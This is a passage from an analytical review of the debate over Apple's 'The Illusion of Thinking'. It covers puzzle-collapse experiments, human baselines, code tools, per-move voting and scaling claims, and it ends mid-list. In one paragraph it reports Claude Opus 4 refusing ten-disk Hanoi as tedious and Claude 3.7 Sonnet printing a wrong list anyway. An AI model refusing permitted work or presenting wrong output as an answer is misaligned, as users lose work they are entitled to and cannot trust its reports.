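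If Kambhampati is right, arguments on both sides are weaker. Mirzadeh cannot infer from illogical text that the process behind it was illogical, and Goedecke cannot be sure that R1 gave up *because* it had called the task impossible. The number of thinking tokens also becomes a doubtful measure of effort. One model trained on complicated mazes often produced extremely long reasoning traces for a grid with no walls between start and finish.

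### Telling poor execution from a missing rule

A man could make the same illegal move as the woman who slipped at move 90, having memorised the textbook wording of the rule and the first 89 moves without understanding either. Their lists of moves would be identical, so no way of scoring the lists could tell the two people apart, though other tests could.

The simplest way to test whether the models know the rule but lose track of the disks is to show them the disks. A person who knew the rule would rarely put a larger disk on a smaller one while looking at both. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. They had an LLM play Hanoi one move at a time, giving a reason for each move and seeing the new position before choosing the next. This did not delay the collapse to larger puzzles. As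 the puzzles grew, the model's choices diverged from both optimal and random play. The team interprets this as the model settling into one habitual pattern of play at each size, which happened to be right for some sizes and wrong for others.

That is strong evidence that random slips are not the whole explanation, since random slips would be scattered. It does not quite prove that the model lacks the general rule, because starting partway through the puzzle adds difficulty. Still, a solver that had the rule should be able to continue from there when it can see where the disks are.

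*The Illusion of Thinking* reports that Claude sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Yet the two puzzles start with the same moves. To move 12 disks to the right peg, a solver first moves 11 to the middle peg, which begins with moving ten to the right peg, so the complete ten-disk solution is the first 1,023 moves of the 12-disk solution. A solver applying the standard rule with a constant error rate should get equally far in both puzzles before making a mistake. Either Claude was not applying that rule, or it abandoned the longer puzzle sooner and listed moves without working them out.

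| Test | Expected if the model has the rule but executes it badly | Expected if it lacks the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the position after every move | Far fewer errors | Errors continue | Errors continued, in the test by Su and colleagues |
| Rename or renumber the pieces | Little change | Accuracy drops | Models followed a supplied Hanoi rule with renumbered disks, but did worse on renamed River Crossing |
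| Compare ten disks with 12 | First errors come equally late | First errors depend on the number of disks | Claude sometimes failed earlier with 12 |
| Put the algorithm in the prompt | Little change | Accuracy rises, if the model can follow it | No improvement on Hanoi |

The results are split between the two explanations. The algorithm experiment and the renumbered disks suggest that a model has the rule, or can at least take one from the prompt, but executes it unreliably. Move-by-move play suggests that a model lacks the rule, and the comparison of 10 disks with 12 weakly suggests the same, unless Claude had simply given up. The results also come from different models, and Claude, R1 and Gemini may not all fail in the same way. Kambhampati's idea that a model approximates an algorithm for a while could explain most of these results, but it is loose enough to fit many other results too.

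Checker Jumping would make a cleaner test than any of these. A researcher could put the pattern of nine colour runs in the prompt and ask for the 24 moves. The model would not have to search for a solution, the answer would be far too short for its length to be a reason to stop, and errors at the rate seen in Hanoi would rarely spoil it. A model that had only lacked the method should then succeed, while one that still failed nearly every time would be unable to follow a simple rule for 24 steps, which is much closer to what the sceptics claim.

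## Whether to judge models against people, calculators or systems that write code

A score of zero on the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi is unremarkable compared with a person working by hand, but very poor compared with a short computer program. The score hardly matters if the model can write and run that program itself. People in the dispute often switched between these comparisons without saying so, although each answers a different question.

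| Compared with | Question it answers | How a zero on ten disks looks |
|---|---|---|
| People working by hand | Does the failure set the model apart from someone who can reason? | Probably normal, though nobody has checked |
| Calculators and other conventional programs | Can a user rely on the answer? | Very bad |
| The same model with software that runs its code | What can the whole system get done? | Almost irrelevant |

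### People

Apple's team didn't test any people on the puzzles. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, count this among the study's main flaws. (All three work for the drug company Pfizer but were giving their personal views.) Human results would have served as a control. People can reason, so if they also fail long Tower of Hanoi puzzles, failure alone cannot show that a model doesn't reason.

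Critics mostly assumed that people would fail. They are probably right about people who have never practised, but the published data cover only puzzles much smaller than those on which the models collapsed. *Co-thought gesturing supports more complex problem solving*, a psychology experiment with about 70 participants, used three and four disks. With three disks, 82.2 percent of people reached the best possible score, apparently meaning the fewest possible moves. With four disks, only 37.7 percent did, and the average solution took 23.4 moves, when 15 would have been enough. The other 62 percent may still have passed by Apple's standard, because its simulator accepted detours as long as every move was legal.

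Psychologists often use short versions of the puzzle to test planning. *Influence of allelic variations in relation to norepinephrine and mineralocorticoid receptors*, a pilot study of psychopathic traits, stopped at five disks and gave people five minutes. In the gesture experiment, people took about 3.6 seconds per move with four disks. At that pace, five minutes is enough for six disks but not for seven. Eight disks would take about 15 minutes and ten about an hour, even without any wasted moves. No one in the dispute has cited human scores for seven or more disks, perhaps because few volunteers would sit through such a long test.

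Practice makes a large difference. In one experiment, psychologists trained people for two days on five-disk problems that took 28 moves, and by the end all of them could solve the problems almost without a mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet does about as well on the 31-move puzzle. A trick also makes the Tower of Hanoi almost automatic. On odd-numbered moves, the solver moves the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, going from the last peg round to the first. On even-numbered moves, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A patient person who knew the trick could quite possibly finish eight or even ten real disks.

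Real disks would make the comparison unfair, though, because the models Apple tested had to list the moves without seeing a board. A closer comparison would give volunteers pen and paper but no disks. Memory would then matter more, and it seems to matter even when people can see the puzzle. In the gesture experiment, people with better visual working memory needed fewer moves to solve the four-disk puzzle.

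Marcus argues that people often fail at the Tower of Hanoi for lack of memory, and that LLMs, which have gigabytes of it, shouldn't fail for the same reason. But most of those gigabytes store what the model learned in training, and the model can't use them to keep track of the disks. For that, it has the text in its context window. A weaker version of his point still holds, because that text has room for far more than a person can keep in their head, and a model could use it to write down the position of every disk after every move.

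Khan and colleagues also think a human comparison would explain why the models used fewer thinking tokens on the hardest puzzles. A person who faces thousands of moves will sensibly give up, and the models may have learned to do the same. This explanation fits Claude Opus 4 quite well, since in the chatbot app it regularly refused to attempt ten disks, calling the job tedious and error-prone. It fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet less well, because a person who gave up would not write out an answer, while that model wrote that the list of moves was too long and then printed a wrong one anyway.

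Marcus accepts that many people fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. In his follow-up, he replies that people build machines to get past such limits, since cars have more stamina than we do and calculators don't make arithmetical errors. That is true, but it addresses what buyers should expect from a machine, while the critics were asking whether the failure shows a lack of reasoning.

Mirzadeh's reply is more relevant because he based the team's case on the models' written thoughts and the algorithm experiment, not on a claim that people have no limits. But human scores would help in judging that evidence too. If people given the same pseudocode and no physical disks also failed at around eight disks, the algorithm experiment would support the team's case much less.

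Human scores would be most useful on the short puzzles, where boredom couldn't explain failure. River Crossing with three pairs takes 11 moves, and Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour takes 24. If ordinary adults usually solve both, the comparison that critics asked for would count against the models.

### Calculators

A conventional program can solve the Tower of Hanoi in a few lines of code. It makes no mistakes with any number of disks, and it lists the 32,767 moves for 15 disks in under a second. Marcus notes that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, solved the puzzle with a program in 1957, and that students still write one in their first semester.

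He concludes that LLMs are no substitute for good conventional algorithms. This is correct for anyone choosing software, because an LLM working alone is a slow, expensive and unreliable way to list Hanoi moves.

Marcus's argument about predictability is better. A pocket calculator runs out of digits at a known point and shows an error, but an LLM's wrong list looks like a right one, and nobody can tell in advance which size of puzzle will be too large. He finds it ominous that models could manage six disks and collapse by eight, because a user who had tested only the smaller puzzle would have had no warning. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of algorithmic tests, supports him. The models it tested solved 80 to 90 percent of four-by-four Sudoku grids but less than 10 percent of nine-by-nine ones. Most of the open-source models did well with three to five disks and failed completely from six.

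The comparison with calculators is much less informative about reasoning. Hardly anyone thinks calculators reason, so the fact that they outperform models shows a failure of reasoning only if reasoning is defined as reliable execution. Marcus partly concedes this when he writes that LLMs can't be trusted to run long algorithms, "just as humans shouldn't serve as calculators", which puts models in the same position as people on that point.

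People get around the problem by using a calculator. An LLM that passes its calculations to ordinary software does much the same, and this is at least an attempt to combine adaptability with reliability, as Marcus wants.

### Models that write code

In his joke paper, Lawsen tested four models by asking for a function in Lua, a small programming language, that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. The models used fewer than 5,000 tokens, while listing every move would have taken about 328,000 by his estimate of 10 tokens per move. He claims high accuracy but gives no scores and ran too few trials to support the claim. He also says these were the same models Apple had tested, but only one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was in Apple's study.

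The program for 15 disks is the same as the program for three. Asking for code therefore removes the variation in difficulty that Apple's team was testing, so no collapse can appear. Lawsen's result is good evidence that the models could produce the method, but even perfect scores over thousands of trials wouldn't show how far they could carry it out.

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, ran a fuller comparison on all four of Apple's puzzles. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking, two reasoning models, along with their standard counterparts, five times at each size. Besides asking for the answer directly, they tried three kinds of help:

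- Python: the model writes a program in the Python language, and an interpreter, the software that runs such programs, executes it.
- Self-run code: the model writes a program and then works through it itself, line by line.
- Scratchpad: the model answers in up to five instalments and leaves itself notes in between.

DeepSeek-R1's results show how much the kind of help matters. Each entry is the number of correct answers out of five:

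| Puzzle | No help | Self-run code | Scratchpad | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanoi, 9 disks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Hanoi, 13 disks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Blocks World, 11 blocks | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Checker Jumping, 3 of each colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the Tower of Hanoi, writing code made no difference when R1 had to run the code itself, and the collapse disappeared only when an interpreter ran it. The prompts for the two methods differed in other ways, and five runs is very few, but the contrast is too complete for chance to explain. It suggests that R1's main difficulty on this puzzle was carrying out the steps. The scratchpad didn't help on Hanoi either, and Su and colleagues found much the same when they let a model see the board after each move. "Tool use" is therefore too broad a term for this argument,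 because a scratchpad, a view of the board and an interpreter serve different purposes.

With Python, the scores were the same at every size, as one would expect if a program works either for every size or for none. DeepSeek-V3, the standard model, solved Blocks World once in five tries with three blocks and once in five with 13.

R1's scores on the larger River Crossing puzzles look suspicious. It scored four out of five with seven, nine, 11 and 13 pairs, but Song and colleagues write that they kept Apple's three-person boat, which makes those puzzles unsolvable. Either the boat was larger or the checking program accepted illegal crossings. If the program accepted them, the score for three pairs is doubtful too.

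In Checker Jumping, all four models scored zero at every size with every kind of help. But three checkers of each colour and one gap can form only 140 arrangements, which a beginner's program could search instantly, so it would be strange if models that could program Blocks World couldn't solve this puzzle. Song and colleagues conclude that some reasoning tasks remain out of reach even with tools, but a mismatch in the format of the moves could produce the same scores.

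They also claim that reasoning models consistently beat standard ones when both have tools. Their own Hanoi results don't support this, because all four models got perfect scores with Python. *PuzzlePlex* (2025), which covers a larger set of puzzles and games, found that code narrowed the gap. The top five were all reasoning models when the models chose the moves themselves, but GPT-4.1, a standard model, came in the top three when they wrote programs to choose them.

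Khan and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on River Crossing. Without tools, the reasoning model o4-mini failed with five pairs and a boat that holds three, and it sometimes wrongly declared such puzzles logically impossible. With Python, both o4-mini and the standard model GPT-4o solved puzzles with up to five pairs by writing a program that searches through the possible crossings.

The two models differed only on a puzzle too large for that kind of search, with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o generated a plausible plan, ran it and presented an invalid solution. o4-mini also started with a wrong plan, but it tested the plan in a simulation and, when the plan failed, replaced it with one that moved people in pairs. Khan and colleagues call GPT-4o's behaviour first-order agency and o4-mini's second-order agency, meaning the ability to check and revise one's own strategy.

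Three chat sessions are too little evidence for those terms. The boat for four also makes the puzzle easy, as it did for Gemini's 100 pairs. Khan and colleagues gave their three pairs a boat for three, so the sessions didn't test three pairs with a boat for two, the version that mattered most in Apple's study. Still, o4-mini's correction is a better sign of reasoning than a Hanoi program, since the model had to detect that its first idea was wrong.

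Newer models also do better when they can work on a problem in stages. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles in two modes: a single answer, and an agentic mode in which the model can take many actions before it finishes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 27.0 percent with single answers and 56.0 percent in the agentic mode, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to 36.7 percent. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the single-answer tests covered 300 puzzles and the agentic tests at most 60.

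### Exams and the Chinese room

The researcher who reran the Hanoi test in June 2025 argued that solving the puzzle with code should count. Even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter, so judging the LLM alone leaves out part of what people use. The researcher admitted that they would almost certainly make an error writing out 1,023 moves, and would write a script instead. On this view, an intelligent person notices that a job suits a computer and writes the program.

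In the appendix to *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple's team replied by comparing its test to an exam. A student complains about doing integrals by hand when software can produce the answers instantly. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out whether the student understands the subject. Marcus had made the same comparison in June, in very similar words.

The analogy suits the short puzzles, because getting three pairs across a river, like integrating by hand, requires a student to choose a method and see whether it works. It is a poor fit for the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 1,023 moves. To test understanding, a sensible teacher would not set a sum that long and give no marks for the method, but might well ask for a program.

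Another rhetorical question in the appendix is how a model that can't reliably carry out steps in order could be expected to write complex code. Evidence can answer this, since R1 never finished nine disks on its own but wrote programs that finished 13. Similarly, many programmers can't multiply two 20-digit numbers in their heads but can write a program to do it.

Apple's researchers then appeal to the Chinese room, philosopher John Searle's 1980 thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rulebook to work out which characters to copy out in reply. His answers convince them that he understands Chinese, but he doesn't. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program. The Apple team takes the story to show that someone can use tools effectively without understanding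 the problem.

Searle's argument applies to LLMs with or without tools. If it is sound, even a model that wrote out all 1,023 moves perfectly wouldn't understand the Tower of Hanoi, and no puzzle score could show that it did. The man in the room follows written rules without a mistake and without understanding any Chinese, and the team asked its models to do much the same thing when it put the algorithm in the prompt. So the story is a better argument against using long Hanoi puzzles to measure understanding than against allowing tools.

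Searle's critics usually answer with the systems reply, which holds that the whole system of man, rulebook and room understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. The argument for judging an LLM together with its code interpreter is similar. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese, and philosophers have argued about it ever since.

A more practical worry is that a tool can raise a model's score without the model using it well. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) tested six models that can call image tools, for instance to look at a picture more closely. The models often called a tool and then didn't use the result, and a minority of well-judged runs accounted for most of the improvement. That supports Apple's wish to separate tool use from understanding. But it applies less to the Hanoi programs, because the interpreter's output is the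 answer and the model can't have ignored it.

### Who gets the credit for the code

Marcus counts the programs as a vindication of neurosymbolic AI, meaning systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, such as code.

The modest version of this claim is right, and those who want to judge the whole system would probably agree. An LLM with an interpreter is a hybrid, and on the Tower of Hanoi it easily outperforms the LLM alone. But the symbolic half is an ordinary Python interpreter, which needed no new AI research, and the neural half wrote the program. The result therefore only weakly supports Marcus's larger view that LLMs are the wrong route and that something quite different must replace them. He adds that a hybrid has to work reliably and in general, and that nobody has achieved this yet. DeepSeek-V3's one success in five on Blocks World, with Python available,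 supports this point.

His stronger objection is that a model may simply retrieve a program for the Tower of Hanoi, since the web has many of them. Song and colleagues themselves call the puzzle a common beginner's exercise. Whether the model remembered the program or worked it out doesn't matter to a user who only wants the moves, but it does matter for judging whether the model can reason. Neither Lawsen's test nor the Hanoi results with Python can distinguish the two.

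### A puzzle with no program to copy

Apple's team writes that tools become valuable when the code for a solution is unknown and the model has to develop it. Both sides should therefore accept a test with altered rules, for which nobody has published a program.

One candidate is the ordinary Tower of Hanoi with one extra rule: the smallest disk may move only one peg to the right, or from the rightmost peg to the leftmost. Every tower still has a solution, because the smallest disk can sit on anything and can reach any peg in at most two moves. In the textbook solution, the smallest disk always travels in the same direction. If the number of disks is even, that is the permitted direction and the textbook program works unchanged, but if the number is odd, the program breaks the new rule on its first move. Replacing each forbidden move with two permitted ones fixes the solution, so three disks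 take 11 moves instead of seven.

A model that merely recalled the published program would solve every tower with an even number of disks and fail on every tower with an odd number. It should be able to fix the program for odd numbers if it understands why the program works.

The towers would need many disks, because a model could otherwise avoid the problem by using a general search program, which is also easy to recall. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, so N disks have 3^N arrangements. A computer can quickly search the 59,049 arrangements of ten disks, but 21 disks have more than 10 billion, too many for a simple script. Researchers would also need to check that nobody had already published this variant, and to change the rule once they had published it themselves. They could give human programmers the same task and interpreter, which would be a fairer comparison than asking people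 to move disks for an hour.

Tests with riddles suggest that models might give a familiar kind of answer even when it doesn't apply. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave models riddles that need a clever trick and similar ones that don't. Claude Opus 4.6 got 98.8 percent of the first kind right but only 30.1 percent of the second, because it often looked for a trick that wasn't there. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also fell below 50 percent on the second kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only from 97.8 to 91.1 percent, so at least one model usually avoided this mistake.

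## The claimed scaling limit and the record of later models

Apple's study tested a single generation of models, but the collapse soon passed for a "scaling limit" on the whole technology. The phrase covered three different claims:

- The effort claim: a given model spends fewer thinking tokens on the hardest puzzles than on somewhat easier ones.
- The compute claim: more inference-time compute does not rescue that model.
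- The successor claim: larger or better-trained models will not overcome the failure.

Apple's team measured the drop in reasoning effort directly and gathered some evidence on the claim about compute. It had no data on the claim about successor models, because all the models it tested, including those of different sizes, were released in the same winter.

*The Illusion of Thinking* uses "scaling limit" in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the abstract, the term refers to the drop in effort, but in the conclusion the paper says this drop suggests "an inherent compute scaling limit". A model that stops early leaves computation unused, so the drop alone cannot show what that computation would have achieved.

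### The drop in effort

The researchers counted thinking tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and o3-mini at two effort settings. In every case, the count first rose with puzzle size, then fell near the size where accuracy collapsed.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues, interpret the fall in reasoning effort as the models giving up. If they are right, the fall looks less like a fixed limit of the technology, because developers can instill or remove such a habit through training.

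At least one later model shows no such fall in thinking tokens over the sizes tested. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on Blocks World and found that its thinking tokens rose in proportion to the complexity of the plan. In its written working, the model listed the blocks it had to remove to reach the ones it needed, then dealt with them in order. It also did well on a disguised version of the puzzle. The result covers one model on one kind of puzzle, and the token count could still fall at larger sizes.

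### More computation for the same model

To test the compute claim, Apple's team measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k separate attempts succeeds. Extra attempts can reveal an ability that barely shows in a single-attempt score. For example, a model that solves a puzzle 6 percent of the time has about a 79 percent chance of solving it at least once in 25 attempts. When the team compared reasoning and standard models at equal budgets, averaging results over the four puzzles, both failed on the largest puzzles at every budget.

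That is evidence for the compute claim, but the team tested repeated attempts, not longer work on a single attempt. In the training experiment at MIT, a small model mostly failed even when it kept going, which suggests that longer work wouldn't have helped much.

With equal token budgets, standard models scored close to reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. The reasoning models had a larger lead on the 2024 AIME, an American school math competition, and a still larger one on the 2025 AIME. Apple's researchers could not tell whether longer reasoning helped more on harder problems or whether the standard models had seen more of the older questions in training. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, so the 2025 exam probably wasn't harder.

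Five months after Apple's study appeared, another team spent extra computation in a different way and got a very different result. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had GPT-4.1 mini, a small standard model, solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. This takes 1,048,575 moves, and the finished solution had no errors. The model had no tools, but an ordinary program organised its work:

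1. For each move, the program made a fresh call to the model. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move.
2. The model answered with the next move and the position it would produce.
3. The program threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens.
4. It kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then went on to the next move.

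The voting is what makes a million moves possible. Suppose a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the vote picks the right move with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). The chance of a perfect solution is that number raised to the power of the number of moves. Short answers in the experiment were wrong roughly once in a thousand times, and with p = 0.999 the formula gives:

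| Lead required | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|
| 1 vote | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and they nearly were. When the team ran the model twice on the same 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But one move in the full solution needed 18 rounds of voting.

The compute claim is false if it means that no amount of extra computation can get a model of that period past the collapse. Apple's version, which concerns repeated attempts at the whole puzzle, still holds. Voting on whole lists of moves can't work when practically every list contains an error, but voting on each move removes errors before they affect later moves.

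Meyerson and colleagues also measured how often models got a single move wrong. Of the commercial models, o3-mini had the lowest error rate, although its accuracy had collapsed in Apple's study. The rates changed little as the number of disks grew. Both results suggest that the difficulty is in producing hundreds of moves in one response, at least when the model has a strategy to follow.

Supplying the strategy probably matters a good deal. When Su and colleagues let a model play one move at a time, it still collapsed. Voting can't explain the difference, because a model that errs once in a thousand moves would solve the eight-disk puzzle about 77 percent of the time without it. But the models and prompts also differed, so nobody can say which change was responsible. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy to study execution separately from insight, and they leave open whether such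 a system is "thinking".

### From the puzzles to "scaling is not the answer"

Marcus called the Apple study "yet another clear sign that scaling is not the answer". In his sign-off to the same post, he described himself as thrilled that people were realising that scaling is not enough to reach AGI. Apple's data do not establish either claim, and the two are separate, since larger models might master all four puzzles and still fall short of AGI.

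Marcus had his own evidence from more than one generation of models, a series of failures he traces back to 1998. A record that long is the right kind of evidence for the claim about later models, and better than anything in Apple's paper. But he concedes in a later post that neural networks handle unfamiliar problems somewhat better than they did in 1998, so the record shows that the weakness has lasted but the limit has moved.

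In his list of seven replies, Marcus addressed the objection that bigger models might do better. He accepted it as true and "always the case", and mentioned a report that OpenAI's o3-pro could solve at least one of the puzzles some of the time. But he argued that outsiders can't tell whether a bigger model has really improved or has been trained on that particular problem. He also said that nobody knows in advance which model will be big enough, much as he had said of puzzle sizes.

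Both points are reasonable, but they support a weaker claim than "scaling is not the answer". The strong version of the claim about later models is that they will also fail at the puzzle sizes these models could not solve. Marcus allows in his reply that later models might solve them, and argues only that every model will fail somewhere and that users can't predict where.

An LLM working alone is almost certain to fail at some level of complexity, if only because of its output limit. The more useful questions are how far the breaking point has moved and whether anyone can predict it.

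### Longer tasks without tools

Nobody appears to have repeated all four of Apple's puzzles, without tools, on the strongest models of 2026. The closest study is *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, which used nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. It tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, and most of them still collapsed.

The Tower of Hanoi is a poor gauge of progress because a model that can reliably carry out twice as many moves as its predecessor can solve a puzzle with only one more disk. On a chart like Apple's, even rapid improvement would move the collapse only slightly to the right.

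*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of task length more directly. Models received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. They were then given a sequence of these words and had to look up each number and keep a running total. The task required no planning and no recall of facts from training. The researchers generated the lists at random, so models could not have memorised the answers.

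They also worked out why small gains in accuracy can matter so much. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects an error, it can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. At a success rate of 50 percent, a model with 99 percent accuracy per step can complete about 69 steps, and one with 99.9 percent accuracy can complete about 693. On a test of single steps, the second model would score only 0.9 percentage points higher.

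The differences between models were large. The researchers looked for the longest sequence each model could add up in one response at least 80 percent of the time:

| Model | Steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

DeepSeek-R1, which Apple had also tested, managed a little over 100 steps. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, and handled about 20 times as many. That increase would take a model from six or seven Hanoi disks to 11 if Hanoi moves were as easy as these additions, but they may well be harder. A model can add numbers in any order and combine the subtotals, whereas each Hanoi move depends on the ones before it. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

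Their study also separates the effect of model size from that of other improvements, which comparisons between companies' products can't do. Within two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, larger versions kept the total correct for more steps, even though nearly all the models got the first step right. These models answered without writing out their working, and the best of them fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 steps.

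The researchers also planted wrong totals in the record of earlier answers. The models then made more new errors, and the larger ones were no more resistant. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 were unaffected. Making models bigger therefore solved one part of the problem, and training them to reason solved another. For this task, the claim that "scaling is not the answer" is half right if scaling means only size, and mostly wrong if it includes everything developers do to improve the next model.

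The best later evidence on Checker Jumping comes from *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a paper by researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. They put a winning strategy in the prompt, which described the positions from which a player can no longer win and told the model to make any legal move that avoids them. As in the million-move Hanoi experiment, a program asked for one move at a time, along with the resulting row of checkers, and chose among the answers by vote.

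The models Apple tested had collapsed at four checkers of each colour. With this help, OpenAI's o4-mini solved puzzles with 11 of each colour in 76 percent of runs, but 16 percent with 12 and none with 13. When it failed, it had usually chosen a correct move but left out one R when copying a long row of red checkers. GPT-5.2 more often added an extra B. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help, though they did not test this.

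These errors also defeated the voting, because the model made the same mistake on the same position most of the time. To get round this, the researchers had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its single-move answers disagreed. The program then compared predictions made from neighbouring positions. The results for GPT-5.2, run at low reasoning effort, show how much this helped:

| Checkers of each colour | Fewest moves | Voting on single moves | With eight-move predictions |
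|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

The last column shows a strong result on a puzzle that the models in Apple's study could not solve at 24 moves, but it needed heavy support. With 17 checkers of each colour, one solution used about 43.5 million tokens, or some 135,000 per move.

The column before it supports Marcus. A user who saw GPT-5.2 solve the puzzle every time with 14 of each colour would have had no warning that it would fail every time at 15 or recover at 16. Different models failed at largely different positions, so Pushkin and Abbé conclude that the barrier is "not a universal limit of the task". This is evidence against a fixed limit, but it also means that users have to find each new model's weak spots separately.

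Without such support, even mid-2026 models collapse on some tasks. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that hides a long formula. The formula takes 12 bits and has many terms, each with its own on-off switch. A term is true if its switch is on and three particular bits are all 1. The formula gives 1 if an odd number of terms are true, and 0 otherwise.

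The model receives the known terms and 32 examples in which the next term is switched on, and has to name that term's three bits. To do this, it must work out and cancel what the known terms contribute to each example. With 127 known terms, about half of them switched on in any example, this takes roughly 2,000 small checks. The answer is only three numbers, so the model doesn't have to print a long list. A random guess is right once in 220 tries.

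| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | GPT-5.6 Sol with code | Claude Opus 4.8 alone | Claude Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures with code were server errors. The models could evidently do the task on a small scale and write a program to do it on a large scale, but they could not do the large version themselves. The scores don't show whether they attempted all the checks or gave up and guessed.

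Koplow and colleagues also report that smaller Qwen3 models collapsed at fewer known terms. In one experiment, a Qwen3 model first solved a step by running code. The researchers then switched off code execution but left the successful program in view. On the next step, accuracy fell almost to chance, and three chances to revise the answer did not help. Having the method helped these models only when something else executed it, much as with R1 on the Tower of Hanoi.

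GPT-5 went far beyond R1 on running totals, which counts heavily against the strong version of the successor claim. The evidence against it is weaker on Apple's own puzzles, because the large gains there came with a supplied strategy and a program directing every step. The weak version has held up well. Marcus predicted in June 2025 that "scores of papers" would reinforce Apple's results, and several of the studies above find the same kind of collapse in newer models, though most attribute it more to execution than to a failure to reason.

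### Broader measures

Scores have risen much faster on other tests than on the study's puzzles. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 percent on it in May 2025, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 percent in July 2026.

This is arguably closer to what people mean by reasoning than copying out Hanoi moves, because the solver has to find the rule. But the result doesn't show that bigger models caused the gain, since developers had also changed how they train models and how long the models work on each problem. Practice puzzles of the same type are public, so Marcus's question about problem-specific training applies here too. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got three out of 100 on the hidden formula with 127 known terms.

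METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. The tasks mostly involve software. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated this length at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Apple tested, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

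These models can run code and check their work as they go, so the figures measure a model together with its tools. They are evidence against the idea that a model whose accuracy collapses on long puzzles must also fail at long practical tasks, but they offer little evidence of whether Claude could now write out 255 moves unaided.

Some recent results also count against a remark that Marcus quoted approvingly in June 2025, that LLMs are "decent solvers of already solved problems". In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Koplow and colleagues cite the claim as a sign that reasoning models have some ability to solve problems unlike those they trained on, though in their own experiment that ability fails as problems get deeper. A claimed proof is much weaker evidence than one other mathematicians have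 accepted, and a single success would not show how often a model can repeat it.

METR's main figure also doesn't show how much shorter a task must be for a model to complete it reliably. A model that succeeds half the time is of limited use if its mistakes are serious or hard to spot. By the formula that Sinha and colleagues use, a model that can complete 1,000 steps half the time can complete only about 322 with 80 percent reliability, and about 14 with 99 percent.

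Under the same assumptions, the length of task a model can complete with 99 percent success would reach its present 50 percent length after about six doublings. That would take three and a half years at METR's earlier estimate of one doubling every seven months, which Sinha and colleagues cite. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) put the doubling time for METR's 80 percent measure at just over four months, which would shorten the wait to about two years.

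## What the study implied for AGI timelines

The Apple study contains no forecast of AGI. Commentators drew one from it, with an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. AGI needs general reasoning that works reliably.
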